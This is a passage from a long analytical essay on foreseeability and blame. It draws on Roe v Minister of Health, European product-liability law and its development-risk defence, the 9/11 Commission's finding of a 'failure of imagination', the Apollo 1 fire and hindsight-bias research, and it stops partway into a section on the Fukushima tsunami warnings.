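The men's barrister argued that Graham should have had the phenol dyed a deep colour, so that any leak would show. Some hospitals did this, and so did Ciba, the company that made nupercaine. The defence conceded that a deep dye would probably have revealed the leak. Graham would only have had to say one sentence to a nurse, and Lord Justice Somervell counted this in his favour. A driver who is late for an appointment has a motive for taking a risk, but Graham had every reason to ask for the dye if he had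 suspected that it might protect a patient. This is good evidence that Graham cared about his patients, but it doesn't show whether he should have thought of the dye.

To settle that, the judges compared him with other competent anaesthetists of 1947. Expert witnesses said that most of them would not have known of the risk either. The first British warning came in a 1951 textbook by Professor Macintosh. American publications had mentioned colouring the disinfectant, but the only British paper anyone could find on the method did not mention a deep dye. Lord Justice Denning warned his colleagues against what psychologists now call hindsight bias, saying, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." He pointed out that this accident had first revealed the danger, and added that any hospital that carried on in the same way after the textbook appeared could expect to lose in court.

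Like the capacity standard, this reasoning allows for the situation a person was in. Its weakness is that it judges Graham by what his colleagues knew, and a whole profession can be incurious. One hospital was already staining its phenol the colour of ink, presumably because someone there had worried about leaks that inspection wouldn't catch. Graham might have thought of the problem himself if he had written to ask Ciba how it checked its ampoules. The judges thought him entitled to rely on Pooler's experience, and they said little about how hard someone adopting a new method should look for its dangers.

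The explanation that cleared everyone may also have been wrong. Leading neurologists disagreed with it at the time. Experimenters found it very hard to make an invisible crack except by heating the glass, and Denning himself thought it extraordinary that two ampoules had one on the same day when none of the others was damaged. Thirty years after the verdict, Graham told an interviewer that he blamed the needles or syringes, which he thought had been contaminated during sterilisation. A later explanation supports him, since it seems that nobody had replaced the descaling liquid in the sterilising pan with water on the day of the operations.

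One contaminated pan explains two injuries in a day far better than two matching cracks do. It would probably also have changed the verdict. The danger of getting descaler into a patient's spine is obvious, so leaving it in the pan would have been an ordinary lapse, closer to Alessandra's than to Nadia's, and the appeal judges held the hospital responsible for its staff. Roe and Woolley may have lost their case because the court excused people for not imagining contamination through cracks, which never happened.

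### Infected blood

By the 1970s, British blood services knew that some donated blood carried a form of hepatitis that matched neither of the known types. They estimated the share at 1 to 3 per cent. For years they could not test for it because scientists had not yet identified the virus, now called hepatitis C. Routine screening began in September 1991. In *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), 114 people infected by transfusions since March 1988 sought compensation in the High Court.

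They did not accuse anyone of negligence. They relied on a British Act that implemented the 1985 Product Liability Directive, a European law that makes producers liable for harm caused by defective products even when they are not at fault. European governments began discussing such a law around 1970, after the drug thalidomide had injured thousands of unborn children. In the Directive's preamble, the Council of the European Communities described liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern production fairly. The Directive defines a product as defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

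Article 7(e) contains an exception, the development-risk defence. A producer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge, when the product went into circulation, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The Blood Authority first argued that the blood was not defective, because the public cannot be entitled to expect the impossible, and then relied on this defence.

Mr Justice Burton rejected the first argument because the public knew nothing about the risk. Doctors knew, but they told patients only if asked, which hardly ever happened. Nobody had agreed to what the claimants' barrister called Russian roulette. Burton held that the Authority's inability to avoid the infection had no bearing on whether the blood was defective, since considering it would bring fault back into a law designed to impose liability without it.

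The two sides disagreed about what "the defect" meant in the defence. The Authority said that it could not have discovered the infection in any particular bag. Burton held that the defence concerns the general flaw, and that it ends once a producer knows, or should know from accessible information, that some of its products have that flaw. From then on, the producer supplies them at its own risk, even if it cannot tell which ones are affected. In this report's terms, whether a given bag was infected was a known unknown, and the defence covers only unknown unknowns.

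Burton's judgment, which legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II* reprints at length, also describes a German case that closely resembles Roe's. A bottle of mineral water exploded because of a hairline crack that seven factory inspections had missed. In 1995 Germany's Federal Supreme Court held that the bottle was defective and that the bottler could not use the defence. Roe, who was also injured because of an invisible crack in glass, had lost in 1954. By the time of the German case, the law no longer required claimants to prove fault, and bottlers knew that such cracks could occur.

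In 1999 an Amsterdam court drew the line differently from Burton. A patient had caught HIV from a donor whose infection was too recent for any test to detect. The court called the blood defective, since the public expected it to be free of HIV, but allowed the blood service the defence. Burton's line is easier to defend. A producer that knows one item in a hundred is dangerous can warn people, insure itself or set money aside, but it can do none of these for a danger it has never thought of.

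Winning this way did not establish that the Authority deserved blame. Burton did consider the facts in case he was wrong about the law, and concluded that the Authority had not taken available precautions that would have materially reduced the infections. According to Hansard (2001), the record of debates in Parliament, the government chose not to appeal, although some points of law remained unclear, because it did not want to prolong the claimants' uncertainty.

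### Knowledge within reach

The defence depends on whose knowledge counts. The British Act allowed it if "a producer of products of the same description" could not have been expected to discover the defect. The European Commission took Britain to court because it thought this wording turned strict liability back into negligence, by letting a company excuse itself by showing that its competitors were equally ignorant.

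The European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997) set a much harsher test than the one Graham faced. The law presumes that the producer had the most advanced knowledge in existence, in any industry, provided only that it was "accessible" at the time. The Commission still lost its case, because British judges could, and had to, read the Act in line with the Directive.

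The court left it to national judges to work out what "accessible" means. Giuseppe Tesauro, the Advocate General who advised it on the case, contrasted an American researcher who publishes in an international English-language journal with one in Manchuria whose article, in Chinese, does not circulate outside the region. He thought it would be unreasonable to expect a European manufacturer to know of the Chinese article. But he thought a single dissenting scientist is enough to defeat the defence, provided that producers could have come across the work. Burton doubted the Manchurian example, since a yoghurt maker might be foolish to ignore research from Manchuria if the region were famous for yoghurt. He suggested that unpublished research kept within a company is a better example of inaccessible knowledge.

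Graham might have fared worse under this test. Ciba and several hospitals were already using a deep dye, and American authors had written about colouring the liquid. The court would have considered only whether the information was in circulation, not whether an ordinary anaesthetist in Derbyshire could have been expected to hear of it.

The wording may make a company liable even for dangers that nobody has thought to investigate. Suppose an ordinary laboratory instrument would have detected the gas from Nadia's seat covers. On a natural reading, existing knowledge then enabled someone to discover the defect, so her company would have to pay although no chemist had ever thought of looking. If no existing instrument could have detected the gas, the company would escape liability. The defence therefore depends largely on whether a search would have found the danger, and takes no account of how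 long or costly a search anyone could reasonably have demanded.

### The directive that covers software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 law for products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. The 1985 law still governs products placed on the market earlier. Liability still does not depend on fault, and a claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Article 11(1)(e) keeps the development-risk defence and now refers expressly to the "objective" state of knowledge.

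The new law defines software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. When judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release.

The new text also makes a less obvious change to the date at which the state of knowledge matters. The old law used the day the product went into circulation. The new text adds the period during which the product remains within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can supply software updates counts as having control. Suppose a company releases a program in January with a flaw that nobody could have discovered, and researchers publish the flaw in June. If the program injures someone in September, the company can hardly rely on what was known in January, because it could have sent out a correction. Manufacturers therefore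 have a reason to keep looking for risks they could not have foreseen at release. However, the two periods are joined by "or", so a defendant may try to argue that either is enough.

Other articles make it easier to win a case about a complicated product. A company may have to disclose evidence. If scientific or technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume that the defect or link exists unless the company proves otherwise. The usual ten-year time limit rises to 25 years for injuries that take long to appear, which are often the ones nobody foresaw.

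Member states do not have to offer the defence. Under the 1985 law, Luxembourg and Finland excluded it. Article 18 of the new directive lets countries keep existing exclusions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also add new ones, but only for particular kinds of product, and only if the exclusions are justified by the public interest and proportionate to it.

Britain has left the European Union and is reviewing its own Act. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is consulting on changes until 14 January 2027. Its consultation paper, *Product liability*, provisionally proposes extending the Act to software and AI systems. The existing defences would stay, with changes to suit digital products.

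### How exactly must the danger be foreseen?

When a claim depends on fault, judges have to decide what exactly the defendant should have foreseen, because almost anyone can foresee that something might go wrong but hardly anyone foresees an accident in every detail.

In the 1921 English case *Re Polemis*, dock workers dropped a plank into a ship's hold, striking a spark that ignited petrol vapour and burned the ship. The Court of Appeal made those responsible pay for the whole loss because the carelessness had directly caused it, even though nobody could have expected a fire.

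The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, rejected that rule in 1961 in the *Wagon Mound* case, named after a ship whose crew had let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding. Molten metal ignited cotton waste floating in the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf. On the evidence, the crew could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. They could have foreseen that it would foul the slipways, but the wharf's owners could not recover damages for the fire, because a careless person is liable only for foreseeable kinds of damage.

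Five years later, the owners of two damaged ships won their own claim over the same fire. On new evidence, the Privy Council found that the ship's engineer should have seen a small risk of fire, and that a sensible person would not have ignored even a small risk that was so easy to avoid. The wharf's owners had good reason not to press this point in the first case, since it would have implied that they should not have been welding above the oil.

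Judges then had to decide what counts as a kind of damage. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left a manhole open under a canvas shelter, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went in to explore, and a lamp fell into the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, burning him severely. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but the House of Lords still decided for the boy because burns from a lamp were a foreseeable kind of damage.

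A year later the Court of Appeal seemed to go the other way in *Doughty v Turner*. At a factory, someone knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a vat of molten cyanide at about 800 degrees. The cover sank without hurting anyone. A minute or two later, a chemical change that nobody in the industry had known about made it give off steam, and the hot liquid erupted over Doughty, who was standing nearby. A splash would have been foreseeable and would have burned him in much the same way, but the judges held that an eruption was different and rejected his claim.

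Philosophers have had the same dispute about tracing. In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), Manuel Vargas imagines Jeff, who at fifteen decides to become a jerk because jerks seem to be popular with girls, and succeeds. As a middle-aged manager, he has to lay off some employees, and he is rude to them without noticing. Vargas points out that no fifteen-year-old could foresee that his plan would lead to this, which makes it hard to trace Jeff's blame back to his decision as a boy. In *The Truth about Tracing* (2009), John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply that it is enough that he could have foreseen treating some people badly, some day, as a result of becoming a jerk.

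Fischer and Tognazzini describe the harm broadly, as the House of Lords did for the boy in Edinburgh, while Vargas describes it narrowly, as the Court of Appeal did for Doughty. Zimmerman and Nelkin and Rickless have a similar disagreement over whether a person must have had that kind of harm in mind or only harm in general.

How a court describes a harm can by itself decide the case, as Roe's injury shows. Every anaesthetist in 1947 could foresee that an injection might harm a patient. Graham foresaw that phenol might leak through a crack in the glass, but not that it might leak through a crack nobody could see. All three descriptions fit what happened to Roe. If the broadest is enough, almost every harm is foreseeable, because anyone who makes or does anything knows that it might hurt somebody somehow, but if the court demands enough detail, no harm is foreseeable.

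In *Roe*, Denning proposed settling such matters by common sense, asking only whether the consequence lay within the risk that the carelessness had created. He applied this test to the men's other argument, that a member of staff must have cracked the ampoules by handling them roughly. He agreed that somebody probably had. But he reasoned that a nurse who knocks an ampoule expects at worst to waste some anaesthetic, because she and the anaesthetist will both look for a crack. He concluded that paralysis was outside the risk.

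A more definite test is whether the precautions a person should have taken against the foreseeable danger would have prevented the harm. The workers in Edinburgh should have left someone to watch the lamps, and a watchman who kept children from burning themselves would also have kept them from causing an explosion. Graham inspected the glass, as the danger he foresaw seemed to require. By this test, the workers are to blame and he is not. The test also suggests that Doughty should have won, since care with the cover would have prevented both the splash and the eruption. Defenders of the decision against him can answer that the cover would still have erupted if someone had lowered it in gently, so the duty not to splash people would have saved him only by luck.

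The test also fits Nadia's vague worry about her new fabric. That worry called for a search, so the broad description is specific enough to hold her responsible if a reasonable search would have found the gas.

### Paying for what nobody could know

If no reasonable search would have found the danger, nobody is to blame, but someone still has to bear the loss. Under the development-risk defence, the injured person bears it.

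The first argument for making the producer bear the cost of an injury is that it chose to sell the product and earns money from it, while the patient often had no real choice. A company can also spread the cost over all its customers through its prices, whereas a paralysed man has nobody to share it with. Sanders and colleagues found that the idea does not conflict with ordinary opinion.

Incentives provide another argument against the defence. The law cannot make a company guard against a danger nobody has conceived of, but it can give the company more reason to look for such dangers. Under the defence, a company pays nothing when its product does harm in a previously unknown way, so it has less to gain from discovering the danger first. If it had to pay regardless, discovering the danger early would save it money.

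The Supreme Court of New Jersey accepted reasons of this sort in 1982, in *Beshada v Johns-Manville*, when it refused to let asbestos companies argue that the danger had been unknowable. It also wanted to spare juries a confusing debate about what scientists could have found out decades earlier. Burton's trial supports that concern, since he heard more than twenty days of evidence about what the blood service could have done, although the claimants were not alleging negligence. In 1984 the New Jersey court limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances, and American courts generally allow companies to argue that a danger was unknowable.

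Denning argued against such liability in *Roe*, saying that if hospitals had to pay for everything that happens to go wrong, doctors would think more of their own safety than of their patients', and initiative would suffer. The people who drafted the 1985 Directive similarly worried about innovation. A company liable for harms no one could have imagined may decide not to sell a useful drug, and courts do not hear from the patients it would have helped.

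Insurance is a weaker remedy than it looks, because an insurer has to put a price on "something else" going wrong. As with the catch-all in probability theory, this price need not be arbitrary. An insurer can estimate how often new drugs have turned out to have unsuspected side effects, but it has little evidence for pricing the first product of an entirely new kind.

Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum raise a subtler objection in their paper on accident law. When a court decides a negligence case after a new danger has come to light, it states what careful people must do from then on, and everybody in the trade can learn from that. Under strict liability, the court merely orders someone to pay. Denning's remark that it would now be negligent not to realise the danger is a good example of a court setting out what care requires, although Macintosh had warned of the danger in his textbook three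 years earlier.

There is little evidence about which side has more at stake. The Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research foundation, studied the defence for the European Commission and found that producers made rather limited use of it. This weakens the case that innovation depends on the defence, though a company might value the protection without ever pleading it in court.

On balance, the arguments favour payment when a company sells a product to many people and can spread the cost. They are weaker for a lone inventor or a new kind of product that nobody can insure. Denning's objection is also weaker when an order to pay implies no finding of fault, unlike an award against Graham's hospital. Article 8 of the new directive mentions that when nobody is liable, for instance because the defence succeeds, a country may compensate the injured from a special fund, preferably one that does not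 draw on public revenue. Roe and Woolley got nothing from their claim, but after winning, the Ministry's barrister did not ask them to pay its costs.

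## September 11, 2001: the finding of a "failure of imagination"

After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, a public inquiry had to decide what a whole government should have foreseen, whereas the judges in Roe had considered only one anaesthetist.

On the morning of September 11, 2001, nineteen members of al Qaeda, the Islamist organisation led by Osama bin Laden, hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the towers of the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in a field in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died. Congress and President George W. Bush set up the 9/11 Commission, made up of five Republicans and five Democrats, which issued a unanimous report in July 2004. The commission found failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management, and called the failure of imagination the most important.

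The phrase could mean that nobody had thought of such an attack, or that people had thought of it but not taken it seriously. On the day the commission's report was published, the Los Angeles Times article *9/11 Report Assails Failures* noted that leaders had been unable to envision the attack and that intelligence agencies had warned for years that aircraft could be used as weapons.

### Who had thought of aircraft as weapons

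The evidence for choosing between the two readings is in the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*, the chapter of its report that explains the verdict. It contains these precedents:

| When | Who | What they considered |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1995 | Abdul Hakim Murad, an accomplice in a plot to bomb airliners from Manila | He told Philippine authorities that he and the bomber Ramzi Yousef had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters |
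| 1996 | Richard Clarke, a White House counterterrorism official | He tried to organise an air defence plan for the Atlanta Olympics |
| August 1998 | Intelligence agencies | They received an uncorroborated report that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center |
| September 1998 | Intelligence agencies | They circulated a report, also uncorroborated, of a possible plot to fly an aircraft full of explosives into an American city |
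| 1998 | Clarke, with defence, aviation and Secret Service officials | In a paper exercise, terrorists seized a Learjet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards Washington |
| August 1999 | The intelligence office of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | In a paper on the threat of hijackings by bin Laden, it named a "suicide hijacking operation" as one of a few main scenarios |
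| Before the attacks | Planners at NORAD, the North American air defence command | They proposed an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon |
| Before the attacks | A trial lawyer at the Justice Department | The lawyer analysed the legal issues in shooting down an American aircraft in such a plot |

Some experts did miss the risk of suicide hijackings. In 1996 Vice President Al Gore led a commission on aviation security that consulted specialists inside and outside government. Its report concentrated on bombs placed aboard aircraft and did not mention suicide hijackings. Clarke told the 9/11 Commission that his concern came more from Tom Clancy's thrillers than from intelligence agencies' warnings.

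The FAA paper is the most important item because it came from the agency responsible for airline security and considered the organisation that carried out the attacks. It judged a suicide hijacking unlikely because Bin Laden would want to bargain for the release of prisoners such as Omar Abdel Rahman, a cleric jailed in the United States, and a suicide hijacking would offer no "opportunity for dialogue". The planners of the NORAD exercise also set the idea aside, as unrealistic and as a distraction from their main subject, a war in Korea.

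So a suicide hijacking was a known unknown. The FAA's analysts were like Ruth, the engineer who knew that hillsides slide but underestimated the chance. The 9/11 Commission itself wrote that the possibility was "imaginable, and imagined". It explained that by a failure of imagination it meant that leaders had not understood the gravity of the threat, so its criticism was that they gave the threat too little weight.

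Nobody seems to have foreseen some parts of the plot. NORAD considered only aircraft coming from abroad, which would have given it time to identify the target and send up fighters. Clarke's exercise involved a small jet carrying explosives. None of the precedents in the chapter combines several large airliners, domestic flights and fuel used in place of a bomb. A week before the attacks, Clarke wrote to Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, asking her to imagine the day after a strike that had killed hundreds of Americans, but even he didn't mention thousands.

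People in one office of an organisation can also know of a danger that people in another office do not. The trial lawyer's analysis could not help an airport screener who had never heard of it. An official who had never come across the scenario was in Tom's position, not Ruth's.

### Whose job was it to look?

After Pearl Harbor, American intelligence agencies developed a method for avoiding surprise attacks. Analysts were to think about how an enemy might attack, identify signs that would reveal the most dangerous plans, collect information about those signs, and arrange defences or earlier warning. The Counterterrorist Center, the CIA unit responsible for warnings about terrorism, did not apply this method to attacks using aircraft. It also did no red-teaming, in which people play the enemy and look for ways to defeat the defences.

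The 9/11 Commission believed that red-teaming would soon have shown that the terrorists lacked a pilot who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. Flight training would then have become a sign to watch for. In July 2001 an FBI report described possible terrorist interest in aircraft training in Arizona. In August agents arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. The head of the CIA received a briefing on the arrest titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but it had no effect on the warnings.

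This is the strongest part of the case for blame, because somebody had both a duty to make the search and a method for making it. The Commission wrote that the methods "did not fail" but had not really been tried. The Center had partial excuses. It had only 30 to 40 analysts, who spent most of their time on collecting intelligence. It had set up a branch for strategic assessment that summer, but the branch's new chief started work on 10 September. It had also applied the old methods carefully to one danger, an al Qaeda attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An analyst asked in 2000 to name the worst thing terrorists could do might well have started with those weapons too.

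It is less certain that a search would have prevented the attacks. Clarke admitted that his policy advice would not have prevented them, even if the new administration had acted on it at once. The Commission thought that stopping two known hijackers at the border would probably not have been enough, because al Qaeda replaced people who could not get in. But some precautions did not depend on finding the plotters. A serious study of the scenario could have suggested stronger cockpit doors, and crews trained to expect hijackers who meant to kill would have had less reason to cooperate. It is unclear whether airlines would have paid for new doors to guard against a scenario that the FAA had called unlikely.

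### Whom the verdict accused

The 9/11 Commission wrote in its *Preface* that it had not aimed to assign individual blame. Kean and his vice-chair, Lee Hamilton, said that they could not trace the attacks directly to any one official's mistake. Press reports therefore presented the findings as criticism of institutions. RFE/RL (2004) reported that the Commission had found a failure of imagination in the CIA and the FBI and had blamed Congress for poor oversight.

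Critics thought this finding excused people from blame. In his review *The 9/11 Commission Report*, Falkenrath (2004), a former homeland security adviser to Bush, praised the history but objected that the Commission had neither identified the officials responsible nor explained how different policies could have prevented the attacks. The essayist Benjamin DeMott called the report a whitewash in *Whitewash as Public Service* (2004).

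The most informative critic of the report was Ernest May, the historian who was the Commission's senior adviser. In the History News Network's *When Government Writes History*, he called it "probably too balanced". Many of the staff came from the agencies under investigation, and some expected to go back. When several people drafted a passage together, they tended to offset criticism of an agency with praise, not all of it deserved. The report treated the two presidents and their closest advisers even more gently.

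May's account also casts doubt on the verdict of a failure of imagination. He believed that Bill Clinton, president until January 2001, had a better imaginative grasp of al Qaeda than almost anyone, but too little authority over the Pentagon, the CIA and the FBI to make them act. Bush complained in March 2001 that current policy amounted to swatting flies. May accepted Clarke's charge that the Bush administration had treated terrorism as important but not urgent, and applied it to Clinton's as well. If he is right, the failure at the top was mostly one of priorities and command.

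The phrase "failure of imagination" suggests that officials lacked an ability, and under the capacity standard, someone who could not have thought of a danger has an excuse. The Commission encouraged that reading by remarking that people do not usually associate imagination with bureaucracies. But its own evidence shows that some officials had thought of the danger and that specialists had a method they did not use, which is less excusable.

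### The Apollo 1 fire

People usually trace the phrase "failure of imagination" to Frank Borman, an astronaut who served on the board that investigated the Apollo 1 fire. On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown inside their spacecraft at Cape Kennedy. Technicians had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly more than atmospheric pressure. A fire broke out, probably from an electrical fault, and all three men died before anyone could open the hatch. NASA had not classed the test as hazardous, because the rocket held no fuel.

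The lines people quote, in which Borman tells senators that everyone had feared a fire in space and nobody had imagined one on the ground, come from the 1998 television drama *From the Earth to the Moon*. It is not clear that he used the phrase "failure of imagination" at the real hearings. In his recorded testimony to Congress in 1967, he made a similar admission in plainer words, saying that he and everyone he worked with had failed to recognise that the cabin contained all three things a fire needs: a source of ignition, fuel and oxygen.

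Yet in September 1966 Hilliard Paige of General Electric had warned Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo spacecraft programme, not to rely on the good record of earlier spacecraft that had used pure oxygen. Shea replied that there seemed to be enough margin to keep a fire from starting, but that there would be problems if one did. A cabin fire was therefore a known unknown for Shea. The danger had not been connected with a routine test on the ground, where oxygen at higher pressure than in orbit made everything burn faster.

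Borman and the Commission spread blame in different ways. Borman had missed the danger himself, and he accused himself first, then everyone else in the programme. This made it harder to single out Shea, who had received a warning, or North American Aviation, which had built the spacecraft, though both NASA and the company later replaced senior managers. The commissioners were judging other people, and they blamed leaders and agencies in general. A confession like Borman's can be generous, since the speaker gives up his own excuse. An inquiry that makes the same charge against others should explain who had been told what.

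### Can a government make imagination routine?

The Commission recommended finding a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". Long and Rovner (2005), in *The Perils of Shallow Theory*, object that it never explained how. They also worry that calls for more imagination, along with a larger intelligence budget, could make it harder to decide which threats matter most. Clarke had similarly told the Commission that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one speculative theory among many, in a flow of tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of threat reports.

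The objection is partly unfair. The four-step method is a procedure, and the chapter shows how each step would have applied to aircraft. Congress also passed a law in 2004 that required a process for alternative analysis, in which analysts challenge the prevailing interpretation. But the first step is to think about how a surprise attack might happen, and the method doesn't explain how to do this, which is the hard part. The later steps are routine work that anyone can check, so it is fairer to hold an agency to them.

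In testimony published as the Brookings Institution's *The 9/11 Commission Report*, a witness told Congress that good intelligence also depends on judgement, common sense and a sensible allocation of resources, and warned against making scapegoats of the agencies when they next failed to predict something. In an exchange with Rovner and Long, *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?* (2006), Amy Zegart instead calls the problem an "adaptation failure", because agencies built for the Cold War had not adjusted to terrorism. Her diagnosis fits the neglected method better than "failure of imagination" does, and it describes a fault that managers could have corrected without foreseeing any particular attack.

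### Wise after the event

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, criticized the Commission's finding. According to the publisher's summary, his book *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (Posner, 2005) faults the Commission for neglecting the scholarship on surprise. *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks* (Anderson, 2005) describes Posner's conclusion as frankly pessimistic: there are strong limits on preventing such attacks, and governments have probably reached them already.

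A law review article, *U.S. Intelligence Organization and Policy*, sets out his reasons. An enemy chooses the time, place and means. The information that might reveal a plan is scattered among agencies, and the same facts support many interpretations. After an attack, the interpretation that would have predicted it looks obvious. People find it especially hard to organise their thinking around something that has never happened, such as airliners used as missiles. Colleagues also discourage dissent, and anyone who raises a false alarm takes the blame alone, whereas the blame for a mistaken consensus is shared.

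Psychologists have measured how knowing an outcome changes people's judgments of how likely it was. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. He did not tell one group how the war had ended, and he told each of four other groups that a different one of these outcomes had occurred. Students who were told no outcome put the chance of a British victory at about 34 per cent on average, compared with about 57 per cent among those told that the British had won. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory was about 21 per cent among students told no outcome and 38 per cent among those told that the Gurkhas had won. In another experiment Fischhoff asked people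 to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they were largely unable to do so.

Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski applied the idea to negligence in 1995. They asked participants whether a city should pay for extra precautions against a flood that might damage a riverside property. One group heard the evidence as a planning decision before any flood, and another heard matching evidence in a lawsuit after a flood had caused the damage. The experimenters told both groups to require the precaution only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 per cent. In the planning group, 24 per cent thought the precaution necessary, while 57 per cent of the lawsuit group found the city negligent for not taking it. A third group judged the lawsuit with a warning about hindsight and advice to consider how else events might have turned out, but did no better.

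Later work supports both findings. Jieying Chen and colleagues repeated Fischhoff's second experiment in 2021 with 890 participants and found a clear, medium-sized effect. Professional training offers limited protection. In a 2001 study of 167 American federal magistrate judges, Chris Guthrie, Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich described a lawsuit and gave different judges different outcomes for the appeal. The judges tended to say that the outcome they had been given was the one to expect. Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan reported in 2016 that German judges also rated a harm as more foreseeable when they knew it had happened.

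Remedies for hindsight bias help a little. In 1977 Paul Slovic and Fischhoff reduced it by asking people to explain how the opposite result could have come about. But Lawrence Sanna and colleagues found in 2002 that asking for many alternatives can backfire, because people who struggle to think of ten conclude that the actual outcome must have been inevitable. Rachlinski has suggested that courts do better to rely on standards fixed before the accident, such as the custom of a profession. Denning and his colleagues did this when they compared Graham with other anaesthetists of 1947.

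All these experiments understate the problem because the participants didn't have to think of the danger themselves. Fischhoff's students had a list of four outcomes, and both of Kamin and Rachlinski's groups knew that the question was about a flood. After a disaster that people failed to imagine, those judging it in hindsight know which danger to consider as well as what happened. A 1978 experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein suggests how much that matters. They showed people a diagram of the reasons why a car might not start, and left several major causes out of some copies. Those who saw the shortened version should have moved the probability of the missing causes to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it.

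The Commission recognised the danger of hindsight. It opened its chapter by quoting the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote of Pearl Harbor that a signal is always crystal clear after the event, and it asked whether its own insights would have been meaningful at the time. An article from the Hoover Institution also compares September 11 with Pearl Harbor. A March 1941 report had warned that Japan might begin a war with a surprise attack, but the defence in December still failed.

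Posner's argument is strong against the claim that officials should have predicted the attacks of 11 September. It is weaker against the complaint that the Counterterrorist Center did not follow its own method, because an auditor could have noticed that in 2000. Posner himself favours several competing agencies, so that a mistaken consensus in one does not become the view of all, which assumes that governments can still improve their chances.

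The FAA paper can also be judged without reference to the attacks that followed. It assumed that hijackers would want to negotiate. A year earlier, al Qaeda had used truck bombs against two American embassies in East Africa, killing 224 people and leaving no more room for dialogue than crashing an airliner would. A colleague reading the paper in August 1999 could have pointed this out. The objection would have justified a higher estimate of the risk of suicide hijacking and a closer look at cockpit doors, though not necessarily ranking suicide hijacking above every other threat on the FAA's list.

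## Fukushima: whether the tsunami was beyond imagination

On 10 June 2008, engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) challenged the company's assumptions by telling Sakae Muto, the deputy head of its nuclear division, that a tsunami might reach 15.7 metres at the Fukushima Daiichi power station. The buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. Muto asked for more studies. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake, the largest on record in Japan, sent a tsunami over that ground.

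Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so operators need electricity to cool it. The earthquake had already cut outside power, and seawater then disabled the emergency power systems on the lower floors. The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted, hydrogen exploded, and radioactive material spread across the region. Two days later TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, said the tsunami had far exceeded the company's assumptions. The Japanese word for this, *soteigai* ("outside the assumptions"), became a catchphrase, and it is as ambiguous as "failure of imagination".

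### What the company had assumed

| | Metres above sea level |
|---|---|
| Tsunami assumed when the state licensed the plant | 3.1 |
| TEPCO's working assumption in early 2008 | 5.5 |
| TEPCO's 2008 calculation for a repeat of the Jogan earthquake of 869 | about 9 |
| Ground under Units 1 to 4 | 10 |
| Highest point of the 2008 estimate | 15.7 |
| Highest flood level around the main buildings in 2011 | about 15.5 |

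The close match between the last two figures is largely a coincidence. The 2008 estimate of 15.7 metres applied to the south-eastern edge of the site. Water coming over that edge would have stood at most about 2.6 metres deep beside Unit 4, and the sea east of the reactors would have stayed below ground level. In 2011 the water came over the eastern side too and stood up to 5.5 metres deep. These figures come from the Supreme Court of Japan's *Case seeking restoration, etc* (2022), a judgment on whether the state owed residents compensation.

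The Jogan tsunami had swept far inland across the plain around Sendai, north of the plant. Geologists had been mapping the sand it left behind since about 1990, and in June 2009 one of them, Yukinobu Okamura, asked at a government review why TEPCO had ignored the tsunami. But a wave of 9 metres would not have flooded the reactor buildings. In January 2024 the Tokyo High Court held that nobody could have foreseen such a flood from the Jogan earthquake alone, according to a case summary by Japan's Ministry of Justice, *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件* (2024). The geologists' research did give a reason to distrust TEPCO's records, because it showed that the coast had suffered larger tsunamis than those records covered.

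### The warning of 2002

The warning that pointed to a flooded site came from the Earthquake Research Committee, a government body of scientists and officials. In July 2002 it published a long-term assessment of earthquakes along the Japan Trench, where one plate of the earth's crust slides under another. It counted three "tsunami earthquakes" there since the seventeenth century, in 1611, 1677 and 1896. In such an earthquake the fault slips slowly, so people on land feel little shaking but the wave is large. Three in about 400 years is one every 133 years, and if they come at random, the chance of at least one in the next 30 years is

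1 − e^(−30/133) ≈ 0.20

None of the three had struck off Fukushima, but the committee thought the next one could happen anywhere along the trench, because the plates met in much the same way along its whole length. It expected a magnitude of about 8.2.

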